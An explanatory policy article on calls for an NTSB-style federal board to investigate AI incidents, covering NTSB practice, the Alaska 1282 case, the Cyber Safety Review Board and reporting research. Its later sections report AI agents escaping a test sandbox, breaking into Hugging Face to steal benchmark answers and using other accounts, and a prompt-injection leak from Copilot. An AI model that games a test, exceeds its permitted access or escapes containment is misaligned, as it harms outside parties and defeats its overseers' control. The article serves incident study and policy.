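# The Call for a Federal Agency to Investigate AI Incidents

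## Background: AI incidents and how accident investigation boards work

On September 8, 2026, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. They want it to have the power to compel documents and testimony, the staff to examine the AI systems involved, and the ability to work with outside experts. In a Guardian article quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they model it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States.

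In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach prompted calls for a federal agency to investigate AI incidents. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

### Agents, sandboxes, incidents and near misses

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. For example, a program that compares hotels, fills in the booking form and pays with the user's card is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests a hotel is not. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable models. They often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program under test away from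 outside systems. An agent's transcript is the record of its run, including its actions and, if the developer keeps it, its written reasoning.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts seriously against its developer's or user's intentions, such as when a shop owner tells an agent to clear out old files and it deletes the live customer records. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It would be a near miss if the agent issued the same command but the records survived only because its password had expired that morning. The two categories overlap, since an agent can go badly against its instructions without hurting anyone. Terms also vary between sources. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI events, and its entry on the July breach, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack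 Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), uses "incident" and "hazard". A hazard is roughly what people in aviation would call a near miss.

Near misses matter because they can reveal hazards before anyone dies. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. According to Bloomberg's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026), NTSB investigators found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had previously come unsafely close there thousands of times. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, blamed entire organisations for failing to evaluate and act on the existing data.

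### Five different jobs

An event like the Washington collision leads to several kinds of official work, including reporting and investigation, which are easy to confuse. Reporting is telling an authority that something has happened. Laws in California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers to report a category of events called critical safety incidents. A report can be a single page written by the company concerned, and the authority that receives it may have no means of checking it. Investigating means gathering and testing evidence after the event to establish what happened and why.

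Auditing means examining how an organisation works against some standard. After the Washington collision, for instance, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manages the airspace around the airport, though an audit can also begin without an accident. Regulating means making and enforcing rules. In aviation the FAA does this, and it also certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. Prosecuting means seeking punishment for a crime, which the NTSB does not do. If a disaster turns out to be a criminal act, the FBI or local police take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

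There are practical reasons to keep these jobs separate. A mechanic will say less if he expects the interviewer to charge him, and a regulator that investigates an accident may have to investigate its own inspectors. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, Congress made the NTSB independent of the Transportation Department in 1974 because the department's own oversight might have contributed to an accident.

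An investigation board, then, is a public body that finds causes and recommends changes but does not regulate, prosecute or award damages.

### How the NTSB works

The NTSB has so few staff for its caseload that most cases cannot get more than a few people's attention. The president nominates and the Senate confirms its five members, who vote on the cause of each major accident (NTSB, 2024). The agency has about 400 other employees, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, and Congress gave it about $140 million for the 2024 fiscal year. One NTSB page gives its yearly caseload as about 1,200 aviation cases and about 60 in rail, road, sea and pipeline transport, but another gives 2,000 and 500.

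The board has almost no choice about which aviation accidents to investigate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) makes it responsible for every civil aircraft accident in the United States, and defines an accident as an event involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. A railway accident qualifies if someone dies, if property damage is substantial or if a passenger train is involved. The board chooses which road accidents to investigate, and it can also take up any transport accident that it judges catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. The fixed criteria prevent arguments about whether to open an investigation, and the board's discretion lets it investigate accidents that those criteria would miss.

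An airline's duty to preserve evidence starts before any investigator arrives. It must keep the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings and all maintenance records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. Nobody may move wreckage except to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public, and anyone who moves it should first sketch or photograph how it lay. The airline must also keep its internal memoranda about the accident until the board says otherwise.

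A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, enforceable in court. NTSB investigators can issue one for any evidence related to an accident, including the contents of someone's personal phone. They can also enter the site, copy records, take objects away and question anyone with relevant knowledge. A witness may bring one companion, who can be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or speak for the witness's employer. The board alone decides when and how evidence is tested. Except where investigators suspect a crime, its inquiry takes priority over those of other federal agencies, and it has first access to wreckage and witnesses. The fines are small. In the 2022 edition of the regulations, the maximum was $1,850, and it applied only to certain breaches. Large companies comply because a federal judge could enforce the subpoena and because they want to remain part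 of the inquiry.

**The party system.** That wish comes from an arrangement which surprises most people when they first hear of it. The NTSB invites the organisations whose staff or products were involved in an accident, the manufacturer included, to help investigate it. It has to. Nobody understands a Boeing 737 as well as Boeing does, and 400 people cannot keep experts on every aircraft, locomotive and pipeline valve in the country. Only the FAA has a right to take part. Everyone else joins at the board's discretion, as a "party", and on conditions:

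- Parties must send technical people, not lawyers or insurers' representatives, and preferably nobody who had a direct hand in the events.
- They work under the NTSB's direction and must pass on what they learn, including the findings of any internal review of their own.
- They may not release investigative information before the board does.
- They check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose a cause, but they take no part in the board's analysis or in its vote.

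A party that withholds information or disrupts the work can lose its place in the investigation. Letting a manufacturer take part raises the concern that it will steer the inquiry away from itself. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, an older study of the board, found that the arrangement works well under most circumstances but described the conflicts of interest as inherent. That assessment seems about right. Although the conflict remains, the rules exclude the interested party when the conclusions are written and put its proposed findings on the public record.

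Accident investigators need access to confidential material, and the law protects different kinds in different ways. If a company marks material as a trade secret, the board may disclose it only if a key finding, a recommendation or the statement of cause depends on it, and only after at least ten days' notice. Cockpit audio has stronger protection, since the board may publish a written transcript but never the sound. In May 2026, members of the public reconstructed cockpit audio from a UPS cargo crash in Louisville using images of the recording's sound frequencies that the board had published. One of them did it in about ten minutes with an AI coding tool. The board took its public files on every investigation offline while it looked for similar material, according to Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). By the end of the month it had restored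 most of them, with 41 still under review.

The National Transportation Safety Board ends an inquiry with a formal statement of the accident's probable cause, which its members adopt in public in major cases. It aims to do this within 12 to 24 months. Its regulations describe investigations as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties" that are not meant to determine anyone's liability or blame. Under section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of a board report on an accident may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from it. Victims can still sue, and they can use the underlying facts, because the board reads the ban as covering its conclusions, including probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports. A separate rule lets a judge who has listened to a cockpit recording in private release it to a litigant if a fair trial requires it, under an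 order that bars further disclosure.

The board can only recommend changes. It cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to make them. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to a recommendation in writing within 90 days but can reject it, and private companies have even more latitude. In March 2026 the board reported on two crashes in which Ford cars running BlueCruise driving automation hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. It found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation and that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash. Ford promised to give the board's recommendations "serious consideration", as Skores (2026) reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. A year and a half after the collision near Washington's airport, the government had made some of the dozens of recommended changes,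 and aircraft there were still getting too close to one another. In one case, a passenger jet came too close to the president's helicopter, as Skores (2026) reported in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter*.

### A worked case: Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On January 5, 2024, a Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug blew off its side at about 14,800 feet. A door plug is a panel, in this case about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, that fills an exit opening the airline does not use. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The event legally counted as an accident because the damage to the aircraft was substantial, so a full investigation began. The following account draws mainly on the NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

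The physical evidence showed fairly quickly why the plug had come off. Searchers found it on the ground under the flight path, but not the four bolts that should have stopped it from sliding upward out of its fittings. If the bolts had been in place and torn loose, they would have scarred the metal around their holes, and laboratory staff found no such scars. They did find faint outlines of washers, so bolts had been there once. Somebody had taken them out and not put them back, and over many flights vibration had moved the plug upward by fractions of an inch until it came off.

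That moved the inquiry from the aircraft to the factory. In September 2023, staff at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, noticed five faulty rivets next to the plug, and someone had to open the plug to reach them. Boeing's instructions required a removal record for such a job, listing each step needed to put the parts back and ending with an inspector's signature. Boeing workers had created these records for the 62 other times they had opened or removed a plug since 2018. They didn't create one this time, so no inspector knew the work needed checking.

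Investigators reconstructed the sequence from other surviving records. In a shift log, managers discussed access to the rivets, and an entry from the evening of September 17 noted that any removal had to be written up first. Badge records showed five members of the door team, including their manager, signing in at the fuselage on the morning of September 18. The plug was open by then or soon after. The one colleague with real experience of opening plugs was on leave. The best evidence was a photograph that Boeing employees had texted to one another on the evening of September 19 while discussing something else. It showed the plug closed again, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

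The NTSB never found out who opened the door plug or who closed it. No one on the door team said they knew. Their manager, who was on medical leave during the interviews, said in a written statement that he did not remember asking anyone to open it. Security footage might have shown who did the work, but Boeing kept footage for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the work. The crew's cockpit conversation was also lost, because the recorder held only two hours of sound and the airline did not secure it before it was overwritten. The board had been asking the FAA since 2018 to require 25-hour recorders on new aircraft.

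A subpoena can't fill these gaps, because it reaches only documents that somebody made and kept, and the duty to preserve evidence starts only with the accident. The same would hold for an AI agent's transcripts if a developer deleted them on a schedule or never stored the agent's reasoning.

In June 2024, during the inquiry, the NTSB sanctioned Boeing for breaking the party rules. At a press briefing on June 25, Boeing's senior vice president of quality told reporters that the company knew which crew had closed the plug. The NTSB had neither verified this nor cleared it for release. It had already reminded Boeing of its obligations in a letter that March, as it noted in a further letter to the company's chief executive. Two days after the briefing, the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the inquiry and barred it from questioning other parties at the August hearing. The board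 also said it would inform the Justice Department's fraud division, according to AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For ‘Blatantly’ Violating Terms Of Agreement*. Boeing apologised. At the hearing, the same executive was taken through the timeline and agreed that the interviews had not identified who closed the plug.

This was a mild punishment. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* noted that the board could not fine the company, and that Boeing kept its status as a party, possibly because the investigators still needed its engineers. The party system's weak point is that the threat of expulsion is least credible against the company whose knowledge the inquiry most needs. The board could still subpoena any evidence Boeing would not volunteer.

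The members adopted their report on June 24, 2025, nearly eighteen months after the flight. The board could do its job without knowing who had handled the bolts, because it has to explain why such a mistake could happen and go unnoticed. It found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The instruction on removal records was more than 50 pages long, with more text on when a record was unnecessary than on when to write one, and people had been failing to follow it for at least ten years. The board also named the FAA's ineffective surveillance of the factory as a contributing factor, a finding the FAA would be unlikely to make as bluntly about itself.

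The board could not establish whether pressure to keep the production line moving had played a part. It had interviewed too few people to judge the factory's safety culture, and a long work stoppage prevented a wider survey. It asked the FAA to convene an independent panel on the question instead.

That was one of 19 new recommendations, 11 to the FAA and 8 to Boeing. The board also repeated five old ones, including the one on the 25-hour recorder. Michael Graham, a board member, wrote in a statement attached to the report that Boeing had taken at least 20 corrective actions before the board issued the recommendations. This is the best reply to the complaint that non-binding recommendations are useless, but Boeing was facing several federal investigations at the time, and nobody can say how much it would have done for the NTSB alone.

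### The Chemical Safety Board

Arnold and Llerena also briefly mention the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates accidents such as explosions at chemical plants. Congress created it in 1990 on the model of the NTSB. It can issue subpoenas but cannot regulate or fine companies, which are free to ignore its recommendations, and a statute keeps its conclusions out of damages suits. Its legal design resembles the NTSB's, but its funding has been much smaller and less secure. It had no money to begin work until 1998, and its annual budget in recent years has been about $14 million, a tenth of the NTSB's. The White House proposed abolishing it in each budget of Donald Trump's first term. Congress preserved it each time, but the White House proposed abolishing it again in 2025. Public interest probably explains part of the difference between the two boards. Millions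 of people fly and want to know why aircraft crash, while a refinery fire mostly concerns the people who work there or live nearby. A board for AI incidents could have the same legal powers as the NTSB and still receive as little funding as the Chemical Safety Board.

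## Before July 2026: a cyber review board and early plans for AI incidents

The United States had already tried to create a version of the NTSB for computing. In December 2020, security researchers discovered that hackers had inserted malicious code into software from the company SolarWinds and used it to break into the networks of federal agencies and large firms. In May 2021, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which created the Cyber Safety Review Board to examine major cyber incidents and recommend changes. The board began work in 2022 and had published three reports by January 2025, when the incoming Trump administration dismissed all its members.

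### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board had another job. Seven came from government, including the Defense Department, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other federal agencies protect their networks. Seven more came from companies such as Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks, Herr told a Senate committee in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Only five people worked for the board full time. Members gathered evidence through formal requests and interviews, according to the board's *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), but nobody had to answer because the board had no subpoena power.

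The president or the secretary of homeland security decided when the board would open a review. A review was automatic only when the government formed an emergency group to coordinate its response to an attack. It had formed such a group for the SolarWinds hack, and the executive order called for a review of that hack, but the board never carried one out. The board's first report covered a flaw in Log4j, free software that runs inside a huge number of other programs. Its second covered Lapsus$, a criminal gang that broke into large companies mostly by tricking people.

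The board's chair, Robert Silvers, said it reviewed Log4j instead of SolarWinds because he and the White House had thought Log4j the best use of a new board, CyberScoop reported. Herr guessed that a SolarWinds review might have exposed the government's own poor security, or that the board might have been unable to get the evidence without a subpoena. Outsiders could not determine the reason because the board had not published its criteria for choosing cases. The NTSB avoids such questions because it has fixed criteria for air accidents.

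Wheeler (2024), in *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*, complained that the board picked uncontroversial subjects whose remedies everyone already knew. Wheeler, a security specialist who was learning to fly, compared this to investigating a fatal crash and advising pilots not to fly into the ground. She admired the members and blamed the board's structure. The members were senior people who also had to consider their employers, and they had no budget and no power to compel anyone. She had also come to think that the board's review of Log4j was a sensible trial run.

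The third report was far more ambitious, and it is the best evidence that a board of this kind can work in computing. It examined a breach in May and June 2023, when a hacking group linked to the Chinese government got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. It could forge logins because it had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to mark a login as genuine. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large outage, and it had not finished an automatic system to replace them. A separate flaw also let the key work for company and government accounts, although it was meant only for consumer accounts.

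The State Department spotted the intrusion before Microsoft did because the department paid extra for a log of who opened which mailbox. The Commerce Department did not have that log, so it could not see what the hackers had done in its mailboxes before Microsoft switched the logging on.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board reached this view partly by asking Google, Amazon and Oracle how they protected their own keys and finding safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft would have struggled to make that comparison itself, since its rivals had little reason to share this information with it. The board made 25 recommendations, including that cloud companies give customers basic security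 logs free of charge and keep them for at least six months.

The board also got a misleading explanation corrected. In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post saying that the hackers had probably obtained the key from a file of crash data that staff had moved to a less secure network. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of the key ever being in such a file. It admitted this to the board in November but called the error "not material". It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly and as the board was finishing its review. Until then, customers were judging their own risk by an explanation that Microsoft no longer held. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key, because it lacked the logs that might have shown it.

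All this depended on Microsoft's willingness to cooperate. The board said the company cooperated fully, and it had good reason to, since the federal government was both a customer and a victim. A company that sold nothing to the government might have declined. Even Microsoft would not describe its thinking about whether to correct the post, because it said this would reveal privileged legal advice. A subpoena might not have overcome that objection.

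The Biden administration asked Congress to give the board subpoena power, but several people who supported the idea of a board were wary. At the Senate hearing in January 2024, Wheeler said that the existing board "absolutely should not have subpoena power", Federal News Network reported. Members from industry who used it might appear to be targeting competitors, and officials might appear to be regulating indirectly. She wanted an independent board to have the power. Her objection seems right, and it would also apply to an AI board filled with engineers from AI companies. The people who best understand the evidence often work for a rival of the company under investigation. Recusal helps to some extent. The Microsoft review led to the board's first recusals, and none of the twelve members who took part worked for a big cloud company.

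The administration's draft law included a useful incentive for companies to volunteer evidence. Nobody could use volunteered information against the company that provided it in a lawsuit or enforcement action, but information the board had to subpoena would have no such protection.

Herr also noted that, unlike in aviation, where the NTSB can leave crimes to others, nearly every serious cyber incident involves a criminal. Herr proposed that the board study why the attacker was able to get into the system and leave the attacker to others. This division is harder to maintain with AI agents, because the intruder may itself be the system that went wrong.

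The board lost all its members on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. The acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, terminated all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* pointed out that his memo covered the board without naming it. The members had recently begun to examine how a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. Katie Moussouris, a former member, thought any successors would probably have to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

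Senator Ron Wyden called the dismissals a gift to the Chinese spies. Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that Brian Harrell, a homeland security official in Trump's first term, replied that every new administration does this sort of thing. Harrell may well be right, but that makes the board's weakness worse, because a board that exists by executive order, and whose members a department head can dismiss, may lose its investigations whenever a new administration takes office. A Senate committee was still working on a law to make the board permanent when the members were dismissed. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers proposed a new board in November 2026 to cover both cyber and AI incidents.

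### Lessons from nine industries

Researchers who worked on AI incidents in these years mostly studied an earlier step, which was how anyone outside a company would hear of an incident at all. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries where mistakes can be deadly or very costly: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established reporting, using a set of earlier articles as a starting point. From the literature on these industries and on AI governance, they drew up a list of seven choices that the designer of any reporting system has to make:

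- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable for them
- who reports, and to whom
- whether to cover safety, security, or violations of people's rights
- how far things must have gone, from a mere hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, ordering an audit or taking regulatory action

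They then sorted existing systems by these choices and asked when each might suit AI.

The first choice affects most of the others. A pilot who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake, so few systems manage to serve both learning and accountability. American aviation separates the two. Pilots and others can report problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the FAA mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The program has collected more than two million reports since 1975.

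Many people have recommended a confidential reporting scheme for AI like the one NASA runs for aviation. NASA runs a similar scheme for the railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers might behave more like the railways than the airlines, because they compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and work in an industry with almost none of the labour unions that help to run some of the FAA's voluntary schemes. The harms from AI are also more scattered, since one model may be in use in a hospital, a bank and a school at the same time.

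There is some evidence that mandatory reporting works. In one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But companies exploit gaps in such rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. Car makers also exploited vague federal rules on which defect documents they had to hand over. One denied that a problem was related to safety and later recalled the cars for it.

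Near misses pose the opposite problem, because there are so many of them. In one hospital study, 82% of the safety incidents that staff reported did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Wei and Heim think AI near misses could be just as informative, and they favour letting people report their own without punishment. But the system must handle the volume, and if the reporting threshold is too low, useful reports will get lost among product complaints.

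Firms that fear their incident records will be used against them in court sometimes deliberately keep fewer of them, which can leave investigators with less evidence. This is a good argument for limiting the use of reports in court and for separately requiring firms to preserve records.

Wei and Heim treat an incident report as only a first step, to be followed by an investigation, and they found that people working on AI had not yet agreed on methods for investigating. They did not weigh the overall costs and benefits of incident reporting for AI, and they left out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system.

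### Finding out why an agent failed

Suppose a theatre cancels its Saturday matinee, and the manager tells an AI agent to refund everyone who booked for Saturday. The agent also refunds the audience for the evening performance, which is still going ahead. The manager could say that the agent misunderstood, which is true but doesn't help anyone work out what to change.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, August 2025) proposed a method for investigating why an AI agent failed. It draws on the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from one person's slip back through working conditions to managers' decisions. The method sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds and lists the records that would help an investigator test for each. The table applies it to the theatre.

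| Kind of cause | What it covers | In the theatre | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-related | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools) | A recent update had trained the model to finish jobs without asking questions | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, a list of changes between versions |
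| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | "Saturday" was ambiguous, and the booking system let the agent issue refunds without approval | The manager's message, whatever the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, condition and errors |
| Cognitive | Mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent noted that there were two performances and assumed that both were off | The transcript, including the agent's written reasoning and its actions |

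All three explanations can be true at once, and each suggests a different fix. The manager can write clearer instructions, the theatre can require approval for large refunds, and the developer can change how it trains the model. The transcript helps investigate every kind of cause because it can show what reached the model and what the model did with it. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for mistakes that show up in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

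Suppose the developer has deleted the agent's written reasoning. The refunds would look the same if a fault in the scaffolding had removed the start times from the booking list, so that the agent had no sign of a second performance. Retraining the model would then be wasted effort, because the fault is in the code. Even a complete transcript can mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer.

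Ezell and colleagues applied the method to a real case but could only partly explain it. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public notices, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had misclassified the hidden text as a genuine request or had identified it as foreign and followed it anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and the details of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

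They recommend that developers store complete logs by default, keep them longer when an agent does risky work, and give them to investigators on request. Practice in 2025 fell short of this. Anthropic normally stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, the same length of time that Boeing had kept its security footage. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage. There are sound reasons to limit storage, since logs contain private messages and business secrets and cost money to keep. The best compromise is probably to delete logs on a schedule but suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects a serious incident, much as an airline must preserve its records after a crash. This would not help if the incident came to light after the logs had been deleted.

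Records alone may also not be enough, because an investigator may need to run the agent again to see whether it repeats the mistake. That requires the same model version, the same settings and the developer's help, perhaps on the developer's premises. CISA had a similar problem when it tried to recreate the Microsoft intrusion. It could imitate how the hackers took the emails, but it could not reproduce the forged logins without the stolen key. Ezell and colleagues add that regulators may lack staff who can analyse such evidence. Without regulation, their whole scheme would depend on developers volunteering to follow it.

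### The proposals of 2024 to June 2026

Most policy proposals focused on collecting reports. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the US government had no adequate way to track harmful AI incidents, and that existing databases drew mainly on press coverage. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, and other groups also called for a national incident database. A government database with reports from companies would be an improvement, because journalists rarely hear about near misses inside a developer's test systems, but someone would still have to check the entries.

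In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed a national reporting system in June 2024, beginning with the government's own use of AI in public services. It also wanted the science and technology department to build the capacity to investigate incidents. This went further than most proposals, though that capacity would not by itself give investigators a legal right to a company's logs.

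A US House committee approved the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act by voice vote in September 2024, five days after its introduction, but it did not become law. In December 2024, five senators introduced a bill to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill focused mainly on safeguards for powerful models before their release. A later proposal would have set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD*.

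A bipartisan bill of June 2026 came closer to letting outsiders inspect AI developers. Developers would have had to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and admit auditors licensed by the center. The auditors would look for critical safety incidents, and a developer that broke the rules could pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Some in the industry objected to the audits and to the amount of data they would have to share. Such an auditor might well discover an incident that a developer had missed or hidden, but working out its causes and publishing them for other companies to learn from is a separate task.

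Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on June 25, 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Moran's office said in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers of the models that the secretary of commerce considers most dangerous seven days to report certain events after learning of them or having good reason to believe they had happened. The secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs if a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and 30 days for other reports.

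The bill covers a broad range of reportable events, including signs that a model is trying to escape human oversight, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the discovery that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. It also covers near misses, defined as serious incidents that were likely to happen but were prevented by luck or an outsider rather than by the developer's own safeguards. The bill exempts bad behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, provided that the model was not in public use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would behave in public use. The developer would be the first to make that judgement about its own model.

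Moran's bill would protect developers in exchange for their reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty, and governments could not use the information to regulate that developer. Victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case with other evidence. The public would have no right to see the reports.

The bill does let the secretary issue subpoenas, conduct investigations and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. The maximum penalties are much higher than the NTSB's fines. But the secretary could use these powers only to enforce the reporting duty, so an investigator would be checking whether the developer had filed a proper report. A determined secretary might interpret this limit broadly, because a report must mention any safeguard failure or other cause the developer knows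 about, and checking for omissions could require examining the causes of the incident in some depth. However, the developer has to give causes only "to the extent known", and the bill does not require it to find them or preserve the evidence. A developer that had barely looked into an incident could therefore comply fully by filing a short, honest report within the seven-day deadline.

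## July 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the gap in reporting law

Three weeks after Moran introduced his bill, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed whose it was, and both companies published more findings over the rest of the month.

### What the public learned in July

The intruder spent a weekend spreading through several of Hugging Face's internal systems before the company noticed it in the week of July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that the company's services use to log in to other systems. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads. Tampering would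 have been much worse, because a corrupted file could have harmed everyone who used it. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It had closed the security hole, begun replacing credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the intruder's log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. A public investigator could easily run into the same problem. Unless it had a suitable model ready, it might have to ask the developer under investigation, or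 one of that developer's rivals, for a version of its model with fewer safeguards.

On July 20, OpenAI described a separate incident in which an unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI had paused that model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

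The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most advanced public model, and on a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can attack software. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability, and it relied on a sandbox to contain them. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the sandbox, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and stole them. OpenAI believed that the agents were only trying to do well on the test.

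OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on its network, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its side by the time the two companies spoke. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the breach "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

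On July 28, OpenAI added seven points to its post alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face that Fortune (2026) likened to a science fiction novel. The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to sell, and the company had since deactivated and encrypted it. During the attack, the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and they had entered a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, but its review was not finished. On July 29, it disclosed that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its account of events and that the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour.

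As far as anyone knew in July, the harm was modest and nobody was hurt. The agents took the answers to a test, saw some internal data and used other people's accounts, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines. It was more worrying that the agents had gone unnoticed for so long. According to Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter that drew on press reports, they were active outside the sandbox for about four days, and OpenAI did not notice for a week.

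Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed the unanswered questions they thought most important, some of them borrowed from the researcher Stephen Casper. They asked how hard the sandbox was to escape and what instructions and incentives the agents had. They also asked how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and then to stop it, how soon it warned the companies affected, and whether earlier incidents had given it reason to expect this one.

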